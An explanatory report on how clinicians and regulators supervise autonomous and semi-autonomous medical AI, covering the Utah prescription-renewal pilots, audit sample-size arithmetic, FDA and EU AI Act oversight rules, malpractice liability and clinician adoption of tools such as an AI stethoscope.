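Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change in vision. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. The software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes patients with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision. The FDA has since cleared two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

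In the trial behind the authorisation, which Abràmoff and colleagues reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. It therefore missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral, and in ordinary use no clinician would look at their photographs. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a repeat screening a year later gives another chance to detect it. A fair assessment should also compare the software with what happens without it, since many people with diabetes never get the eye examination they need.

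In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for its ChestLink software, allowing it to be sold in Europe. ChestLink writes the final report on a chest X-ray only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all other X-rays.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran a commercial tool of this kind on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The tool recognised 99% of the abnormal images, compared with 72% for the radiologists' original reports. It cleared 130 X-rays as normal, but ten of them, or one in 13, were abnormal. The error rate was this high despite the tool's sensitivity partly because nearly three-quarters of these hospital patients had some abnormality. Radiologists would also still have read more than nine in ten of the X-rays. AITIC's software, working in a screening population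 where cancer is rare, could set aside a far larger share.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying standalone AI on a task that depends much more on what the patient says. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has interviewed patients who want to renew a prescription and recommended whether to renew it. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

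The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's software to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days from a fixed list of drugs, but not to start a drug or change a treatment plan. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months, and either party can end it at any time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list has 191 drugs and no injectables. Every month, the company has to report how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows of.

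In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce explains how physician review is supposed to shrink:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The software sends renewals to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews them soon afterwards.
3. The software renews prescriptions, and physicians review a random sample.

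Under the original plan, as Healthesystems describes it, phase one covered the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the state's letter implies. The state has since tightened the requirements for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can leave phase one, and the office still has to approve the move. The office also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list.

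In the first five months, the software recommended renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests and escalated the other 280 to a physician. Reviewing physicians approved about 655 of the 720 and wanted more information, such as a blood test, on the remaining 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and thought the extra information unnecessary in most cases, leaving about 22 renewals that neither physician endorsed. Physicians considered about 87 of the 280 escalations overly cautious.

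This gives two agreement rates, 91% after one review and 97% after two. The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody reread the 655 renewals the first physician had approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, both physicians could approve a blood pressure drug that was making the patient faint. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides state that clinicians agree with the software as often as with each other, which is only partly reassuring for the same reason.

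Access to the patient's medical record would address part of this problem. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require this access. According to the slides, changes to the pilot include improved requirements for records, and an independent evaluation has begun.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

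In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a fair defence of phase one, but the Board was worried about software approving refills without a physician, which does not happen in phase one. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one, so none of the published results come from the software acting alone. The initial term runs to October 2026, and extending it requires a new decision by the office.

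### Limits, escalation and stopping rules

Without a check on each output, safety depends on what the system may do, when it must hand patients over to a clinician, and when someone must switch it off. Another Utah pilot has unusually explicit rules on all three. Nolla Health's software diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels. It may not prescribe oral drugs, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

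A rule that excludes pregnant patients, unlike a doubt score, applies no matter how confident the software is. But it still depends on the patient knowing that she is pregnant and saying so.

At first, two physicians must approve every Nolla prescription. The company can apply for lighter review after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement, provided the system never failed to stop when an exclusion applied. Physicians then review issued prescriptions weekly, and eventually audit at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and either one returns the system to full physician review.

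Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend expanding the AI's role in stages. At first, it only watches and raises alerts. It may recommend actions once there is evidence that it is reliable, and act directly, within narrow limits, once there is stronger evidence. Utah's software, by contrast, does the whole job from its first day while the state gradually withdraws the physicians. Under either approach, the amount of evidence needed at each step can be calculated.

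### What 250 reviewed cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^250. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2%, or 120 errors in every 10,000 outputs. For any reasonably large number n of error-free outputs, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n, so physicians would need to review about 3,000 outputs without finding an error to lower it to 0.1%.

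If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the bound for 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 2%.

The calculation also shows why Utah was right to require physician review of 250 prescriptions in each medication group. Under the old rule, a group that made up 4% of requests would have contributed about ten cases to the total. Ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The new rule requires more physician review, which would come to 2,500 prescriptions if there were ten groups.

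Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs in a third Utah pilot, must meet stricter agreement rates than Nolla. According to a Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy fact sheet, the rate must be more than 98% for the first 250 requests, which physicians review beforehand, and more than 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both miss the first target, but its list of drugs is much broader.

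Small samples make such targets less strict than they sound. A target of more than 98% agreement in 250 cases allows four disagreements, so software that truly agrees with physicians only 97% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing. The next 1,000 cases are a much harder test for such software, which is a good reason to review all of them rather than a tenth.

Changes to the software weaken this evidence. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it escalated too cautiously. That may well help patients, but those requests are near the boundary between approval and escalation, and the old version's approvals are little evidence of how safely the new version will handle them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the legal scholar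 Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors substantially change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. A cautious regulator would restart the count for the types of case a change affects.

### How many cases should an audit include?

If reviewers check only a random sample of cases, the sample has to be large enough to contain some errors. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases and gets 50 (0.5%) wrong. A random audit of 100 cases will contain none of those errors about 61% of the time (0.995^100).

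| Cases audited | Chance of finding no error, if reviewers notice all errors | Chance of finding no error, if they notice 60% | Upper bound on the error rate after a clean audit, if they notice all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 74% | 3% |
| 300 | 22% | 41% | 1% |
| 600 | 5% | 16% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 5% | 0.3% |

An audit's ability to detect errors depends on how many cases it covers, which the percentage alone doesn't show. In a service with 10,000 cases a month, a 10% audit covers 1,000 cases and has a good chance of finding errors. In a service with 500, it covers only 50 and, at the same error rate, would find no errors 78% of the time. Small services have to audit a larger share, pool results with others that use the same version of the AI, or wait longer for a reliable result.

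Auditing 600 cases at four minutes each takes 40 hours, while checking all 10,000 at two minutes each would take 333. However, the audit finds only about three of the 50 errors, after the software has already acted, and does nothing to protect the other 47 patients. An audit is useful when it leads somebody to repair or stop the system before the next 10,000 cases, so it suits errors that harm few people or can still be corrected. It is a poor replacement for a timely check when a single error could kill.

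Random samples are the only fair way to estimate the overall error rate, but they are an inefficient way to find errors. A hospital can add a second, targeted sample of cases that are close to the threshold, involve riskier drugs, or come from groups with few patients. It should calculate the overall error rate from the random sample alone, because cases chosen for being more likely to contain errors will make the software look worse than it is.

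A stopping rule for audits has to balance false alarms against slow detection. With 600 cases audited every month, a stable error rate of 0.5% produces three errors a month on average. If the hospital pauses the system whenever it finds seven or more, it will pause a system whose error rate hasn't changed about one month in 30. If the error rate doubles to 1%, the same rule will trigger a pause in only about 39% of months. Combining results over several months makes it easier to tell the two rates apart, but more patients are treated in the meantime.

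Drift alarms can react sooner because they don't need anyone to know the right answer. Drift is a change in performance as patients, equipment or medical practice change. Software can track the share of cases it flags, the average age of patients and the share of poor-quality images, and alert staff if any of these changes. Someone then has to check whether the outputs have got worse.

### A monitoring plan for prostate scans

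Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, worked out what supervision might involve for software that triages prostate MRI scans. In their example, the software closes a scan when it is highly confident that there is no significant cancer, and its output becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists read all the others. The paper is a legal analysis without patient data, but it gives each group in the hospital a practical part:

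- Radiologists reread a random sample of the closed scans and review cases in which later findings contradicted the software.
- MRI operators check image quality and report scanner settings that might mislead the software.
- Urologists and pathologists report important mismatches between the software's result and what they find.
- The hospital's imaging system records each output, the software version, and any override with a short reason.

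Some warning signs appear before anyone misses a cancer. For example, the software may start to give uncertain results for obvious, advanced tumours. Radiologists will still read those scans, so the patients are safe, but the software has probably become less reliable and staff should tell the manufacturer.

If several scans the software closed turn out to show significant cancer, the hospital reports the cluster as a suspected serious incident and keeps the scans and outputs for investigation. It might then stop the software from closing any scans, or just those made with a particular scanner setting, and send them to radiologists until the manufacturer has fixed the problem. After an update that changes the thresholds, the hospital records who approved it and what they tested, and may send borderline scans to radiologists for a while.

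Shojaei and colleagues leave open how many closed scans to reread. They cite a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from this kind of triage. Suppose a hospital with 2,000 prostate scans a year lets the software close 250, and five of those show a significant cancer. A random 10% sample would be 25 scans, and about 59% of the time it would include none of the five cancers. Rereading all 250 would undo the reduction in workload. A single hospital of this size can't supervise the software by random sampling alone, so it would have to combine its results with other hospitals' or depend on the urologists and pathologists.

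A missed cancer can stay out of those reports for years, because a man whose scan the software has closed may not have a biopsy. A prostate service could count these cancers by checking closed scans against a cancer registry, much as breast screening counts interval cancers, but the results would arrive long after the software had changed.

### How common is monitoring after launch?

The little evidence available suggests that clinician oversight of AI after launch is rare, or at least rarely reported. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system once it was in use.

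Yesil takes this to mean that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which goes further than the finding allows. A team that publishes soon after launch may have little monitoring to report, and a hospital's engineers may track a system without giving clinicians a formal role. There were also only twelve studies, and even if they were a random sample, the absence of such a mechanism in all of them would be compatible with up to 22% of deployments having one.

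That would still leave nearly four in five without one. The Utah pilots therefore look unusually open, with published agreements and monthly reports, although the company supplied the results published so far. Most hospitals that buy clinical AI have no state office asking for monthly figures, so they have to decide for themselves who will audit the software, how many hours the auditors get, and who has the authority to turn it off.

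## What do regulators and courts expect the clinician to check?

Regulators determine which software needs approval and what its users must be able to do with it, while medical boards and courts determine who is responsible for a harmful error. American and European rules mostly require that clinicians be able to check the software's outputs, and neither set of rules contains a general requirement that they check every one. Fear of liability can make clinicians check more than regulators require.

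### The American exemption for advice a clinician can review

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision support. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, exempt software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
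2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current official interpretation. The agency issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in ways other than those it describes.

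The first criterion excludes many of the best-studied tools. The thyroid tool analyses an ultrasound image, so it is a device even if the endocrinologist can easily review its reasoning. The same is true of software that reads mammograms. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they built it, and how well it performed in validation studies. Each output should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching the patient's record to a practice guideline. It shows which facts match which criteria and reports any missing information, so a clinician can follow each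 step.

A machine-learning model is much harder to review in this way. If it predicts that a patient has a 30% chance of deteriorating, the clinician can't determine from a description of its training data and average accuracy whether 30% is right for this patient. The FDA wants her to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it accepts a summary of the general approach, written at the user's level. She may therefore be able to review the "basis" of a recommendation in the FDA's sense without being able to verify the recommendation itself.

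The heart-sound trial suggested that general accuracy figures may not make her more careful either. A note that this patient's potassium result is missing seems more useful because it gives her a reason to doubt one particular output, like the case-specific warnings in the trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues.

Whether software meets the third criterion also depends on the form of its output. A list of options, ranked or unranked, can meet it, but a single specific diagnosis or instruction normally does not. Even so, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Lists are not clearly safer, since the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment seemed more likely to accept a wrong first diagnosis when it came in a ranked list.

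### What the exemption leaves out

National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. Such software still fails the fourth, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the recommendation independently. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

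This test covers the urgency of the decision but not the clinician's workload. A family doctor with a full waiting room may have no more time to review a routine recommendation than an emergency doctor has to review an urgent one. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA simply states that the clinician is expected to have enough time and training.

The exemption also depends on what the developer intends and provides, so software can qualify even if no clinician opens the explanation. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that their design makes independent review possible. It discusses automation bias as a reason for the fourth criterion, but it doesn't recommend testing how many planted errors clinicians catch. A developer could therefore meet the criterion with a clear, well-organised explanation that doesn't help clinicians reject wrong advice.

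Congress allowed the government to bring exempt software back under regulation if its use is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Officials must consider how likely and severe the harm would be if the software failed, and whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review its advice. They must also publish their evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment.

Software that fails the criteria is regulated as a device rather than banned. The FDA can authorise it for use with a clinician's review or without one, as it did for the eye-screening software LumineticsCore. Neither route involves a general duty to check every output, although a particular authorisation may limit how a product can be used.

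### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with oversight more directly. It treats medical software as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Shojaei and colleagues explain that this category covers devices in class IIa and above.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

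- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 covers "deployers", the organisations or professionals that use the system. A hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system works. A doctor who runs her own practice can also be a deployer.

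Awareness of automation bias is a sensible goal, but there is little evidence that it protects against the bias. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the AI-trained physicians in the earlier trial of planted errors scored 90% with sound advice and 76% with flawed advice. The power to override is similarly weak, because clinicians use it only when they suspect an error. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could override the AI but still accepted many wrong answers.

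These duties don't apply to AI in medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. Freshfields explains that the high-risk rules now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26.

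The duties could still change before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements while keeping the power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and Parliament declined to include this exemption in the amendment they agreed in May 2026. However, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the exemption to be discussed again in a separate revision of device law. Current device law does not specifically require human oversight, although Shojaei and colleagues note that its general safety rules could imply a requirement for a way to override the software.

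### Does European law require a check of every output?

Shojaei and colleagues find the AI Act ambiguous about what "oversight" requires. It could mean verifying each output, such as confirming a lesion the software has marked, or making sure the whole system works properly, for example by reviewing its logs. They prefer to match the intensity of oversight to the system's autonomy. Expert review of every case would undermine the purpose of triage for their prostate software, which closes some scans by itself.

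The wording of the EU AI Act suggests that legislators did not intend to require clinicians to confirm every medical output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for medical software.

The manufacturer's instructions for a particular product can still require a radiologist to confirm every result. Hospitals must follow those instructions, so they would have to arrange the checks. A manufacturer may well choose this requirement because it is easier to justify than a claim that the software is safe on its own. Whether to check everything then depends more on each product's approved use than on the general law.

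Toro-Tobon and colleagues, by contrast, write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This fairly describes how regulators expect many products to work. Several of the FDA's examples involve a draft that a professional should review, revise and finalise. But an expectation about how people will use a product is different from a legal duty to check every output, and a hospital that confuses the two may require more checking than the law does.

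### Who answers for an error?

Medical boards and malpractice suits affect American doctors more directly than the FDA's rules on software do. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, adopted a policy that holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm (quoted in Ashoo). The policy accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still requires her to interpret the output and justify her decision.

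The federation's policy is a recommendation and doesn't settle what a court would decide. In a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm. The test is whether a competent doctor would have acted the same way with the same information, so it isn't automatically negligent to leave an output unchecked or to follow one that turns out to be wrong.

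The policy requires more than many doctors can do. Ashoo divides checking a language model's answer into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the stated facts, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first step is straightforward, but the last can require her to reconstruct the whole argument, in which case the AI saves her little work.

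Ashoo also describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. Thirteen per cent of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, the participants were inexperienced and the model is old, so the figure doesn't apply to specialists using current software. But if clinicians don't look harder when an error would do more harm, holding them responsible may not be enough to make them catch the worst errors.

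### How mock jurors judge following and overriding

Experiments with mock jurors suggest AI advice affects how people judge the doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

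When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice, but when it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. A doctor worried about lawsuits was therefore safest giving standard care that the AI recommended.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested a situation closer to the thyroid example. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient was suing. They were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect, most clearly for the brain bleed.

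These experiments show how people react to short written summaries. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

If real jurors react similarly, the endocrinologist has a reason to accept the flag even when she thinks it is wrong. An unnecessary biopsy may hurt the patient, but she can justify it by pointing to the tool's warning. If she overrides the warning and the nodule is cancer, the record shows that she dismissed a correct warning. Liability could therefore make her check more outputs but also make her less willing to reject the wrong ones. Recording the tool's false-alarm rate might help. In the earlier screening example, only about one flag in ten was correct, and a jury that knew this might be less surprised that a radiologist had dismissed one.

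### Why a clinician may check everything anyway

Liability changes the calculation in the earlier comparison of 1,000 outputs. With good flags, 800 outputs are unflagged and 12 of them are wrong. Checking each of the 800 for two minutes takes 1,600 minutes and catches about seven errors. If the harm to patients from each error is equivalent to 100 minutes of checking time, the checks prevent harm equivalent to only about 720 minutes, so the hospital should leave these outputs unchecked.

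Suppose that one missed error in 50 leads to a complaint or lawsuit, and that each of these takes 200 hours of the clinician's time and worry. If she hasn't checked the output, she loses an average of 240 minutes per missed error. If she has checked it and documented her review, suppose the risk of a complaint or lawsuit is half as high, so the average falls to 120 minutes.

| | Check none of the 800 unflagged outputs | Check all 800 for two minutes |
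|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 0 minutes | 1,600 minutes |
| Expected errors missed | 12 | 4.8 |
| Expected personal cost of complaints | 2,880 minutes | 576 minutes |
| Total for the clinician | 2,880 minutes | 2,176 minutes |

Checking everything saves the clinician about 700 minutes overall, even if she gives no weight to the patients' interests. These numbers are invented, and a low enough risk of lawsuits would reverse the result. But the example shows that a clinician can have a good reason to make checks that the hospital would consider wasteful. The physicians who fully reviewed their software's reports on patients with chronic disease gave responsibility as their reason.

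About a quarter of the reduction in the clinician's personal cost comes from errors she still misses, because a documented review makes her look more careful. This benefit depends on the record of a check, whether or not the check helps the patient. A clinician under pressure could get much of it by opening each output and clicking "reviewed".

A better flagging system reduces this incentive only if it leaves fewer errors among the unflagged outputs. A hospital that wants clinicians not to check those outputs should put the policy in writing and accept responsibility for the resulting errors, because otherwise each clinician takes a personal risk to save the hospital time.

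### The dispute over clinician review

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the BMJ that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. They say this assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also find errors in software they can't inspect. The experiments with planted errors support their view that clinician review shouldn't be treated as a failsafe.

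How much responsibility shifts to the clinician depends on the product. Developers of radiology software keep legal duties under device law, whatever the radiologist does. But Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that primary care doctors often use general-purpose language models. Both kinds of tool are often not regulated as medical devices. If no regulator or hospital committee has tested such a tool, the clinician may be the only safeguard.

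In the Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and consider human review symbolic. They argue that AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, that a single supposedly neutral reviewer can't see harms to people who belong to particular combinations of groups, and that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the AI's output.

The second reason is especially strong because it would hold even if clinicians had unlimited time. A doctor who reviews one patient at a time can't see that a tool is wrong more often for one group than another, much as the physicians in the drug experiments didn't notice that their labels were meaningless.

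Clinicians do catch some errors, so describing their review as symbolic is too sweeping. Radiologists in the German screening study found 20 cancers among mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, and physicians who reviewed Google's g-AMIE consistently corrected details it had made up. Whether clinicians catch enough errors for review to be worthwhile depends on the task.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Moving liability would fix part of the incentive problem, because a hospital that pays for both checking and missed errors has reason to balance them. Hospitals can also give clinicians more time, and developers can improve the software, while an individual doctor can do neither.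 But a clinician with no liability would have less reason to check carefully, since she would still bear most of the effort. Sharing responsibility between clinicians and these organisations is probably better than placing all of it on either side.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen would rather fix clinician review. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their proposal to build four conditions into every stage of a tool's life, from purchase to retirement, instead of relying on individual vigilance. The law covers some of these conditions better than others.

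| Condition for useful oversight | US exemption for decision support | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | The FDA recommends a plain-language account of its methods, data and validation | Overseers must have training and be able to understand the system's limits |
| Time to assess outputs | Time-critical software doesn't qualify, but there is no limit on workload | Overseers must have the necessary support, but there is no minimum time |
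| Authority to challenge the system | The software must not be intended to replace or direct the clinician's judgement | Overseers must have authority and be able to override outputs |
| Practical ability to intervene | The clinician makes the final decision | Overseers must be able to stop the system |

Time is the weakest entry in both columns and the condition that conflicts most with the reason for buying the tool. A hospital can spend an afternoon writing a policy that gives clinicians authority to override the software, but giving them two more minutes per output means hiring staff, seeing fewer patients or checking fewer outputs.

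UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend the clinician's responsibility for treatment decisions. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that treatment is different because there is often no single correct answer. A guideline may not fit a patient who has several illnesses or who cares more about staying at home than about living longer. When a doctor departs from the guideline for that patient's sake, "someone must answer for that deviation."

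Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently than a system that faces no consequences would. That is plausible, but personal risk doesn't always improve judgement. It can make a doctor think about the patient, and it can also lead her to order a biopsy for fear of being sued.

Their position is compatible with much of the BMJ's criticism. They argue that a doctor is truly accountable only if she thinks the decision through herself and has something to lose if it goes wrong. A doctor who approves 50 outputs an hour without thinking about them doesn't meet the first condition, even if her name is on every one. Their argument supports keeping a doctor in charge of choices that depend on a patient's goals, but it doesn't show that she should recheck every measurement or diagnosis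 the software produces.

The medical boards' policy would be easier to defend if it made a similar distinction. The endocrinologist can reasonably answer for how she weighed the flag against her own examination and whether she discussed the risks of a biopsy with her patient. But if a software update caused the tool to label harmless cysts as cancer in every clinic that used it, she could not have known that from one scan. The developer and the hospital could detect that fault more easily, so they should answer for it.

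## How does the burden of oversight affect adoption and trust?

A clinician who doesn't want to check a tool's outputs, or to answer for its mistakes, can often stop using it. The tool then saves no time and catches no errors, however accurate it is. But clinicians also abandon tools that are awkward, poorly tested or legally risky, so falling use doesn't by itself show that the burden of checking was the cause.

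### Trust and trustworthiness

Strong and colleagues define trust as a person's willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on what they expect of the system. Reliance is what the person then does with the system's outputs. A tool is trustworthy if it performs well enough at a particular task, on particular patients, to justify following it.

Clinicians' trust in a tool, their reliance on it and its actual reliability often don't match. The physicians who prescribed according to meaningless drug labels trusted and relied on a tool that warranted neither. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, clinical officers saw AI Consult as an aid that made their reasoning more thorough and left them free to decide, according to a separate evaluation that Agweyu and colleagues cite. Yet they often failed to act on its red alerts, most of which were sound. A doctor with a full waiting room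 may also click "accept" on a recommendation she doesn't trust.

A tool can also deserve trust in some settings and not in others. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review trials of software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. In 12 English hospitals, the share of procedures that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 48.4% to 56.6% with the software. Among people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, doctors found an average of 0.64 adenomas per procedure with or without it. An endoscopist who paid close attention to the marks in patients like those in the English trial, but little attention in people with Lynch syndrome, would probably find just as many adenomas.

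Research on trust mostly measures attitudes. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those asked people how much they trusted the system or how willing they were to use it. Fewer looked at behaviour or at whether trust matched the system's performance. As the drug experiments showed, people's answers may not predict their behaviour, so a hospital that surveys its staff and finds high trust has learned little about whether they use the tool or use it well.

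### The AI stethoscope trial

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether clinicians take up a diagnostic AI tool in ordinary practice. The British trial randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The 96 practices with the device had about 702,000 registered patients, and the other 109 had about 851,000.

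The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Three algorithms then give a yes or no for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes) and valve disease. Regulators had approved all three algorithms. Under the TRICORDER protocol, clinicians used the device at their own discretion, with no rules about which patients to include.

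After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The share of diagnoses made in general practice, rather than through emergency hospital admissions, was no higher either. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf reports 1,342 new cases in the stethoscope practices and 1,984 in the others, or 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients. That gap is wider than the published ratio implies, presumably because the ratio adjusts for differences between the practices.

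This result measures the effect of giving practices the device, whether or not anyone used it, and few clinicians used it much. The 972 who tried it made 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that five practices made 34% of the recordings, so the other 91 averaged fewer than two a week each. By the twelfth month, nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device altogether. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* gives a figure of 70%, which includes practices that still used it occasionally.

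### What happened to patients who were examined?

Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients whom clinicians had examined with the device to similar patients in the other practices. According to the results quoted by StatsChat (2026), the examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure (1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation (2.24 to 5.32), and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease (1.09 to 3.40).

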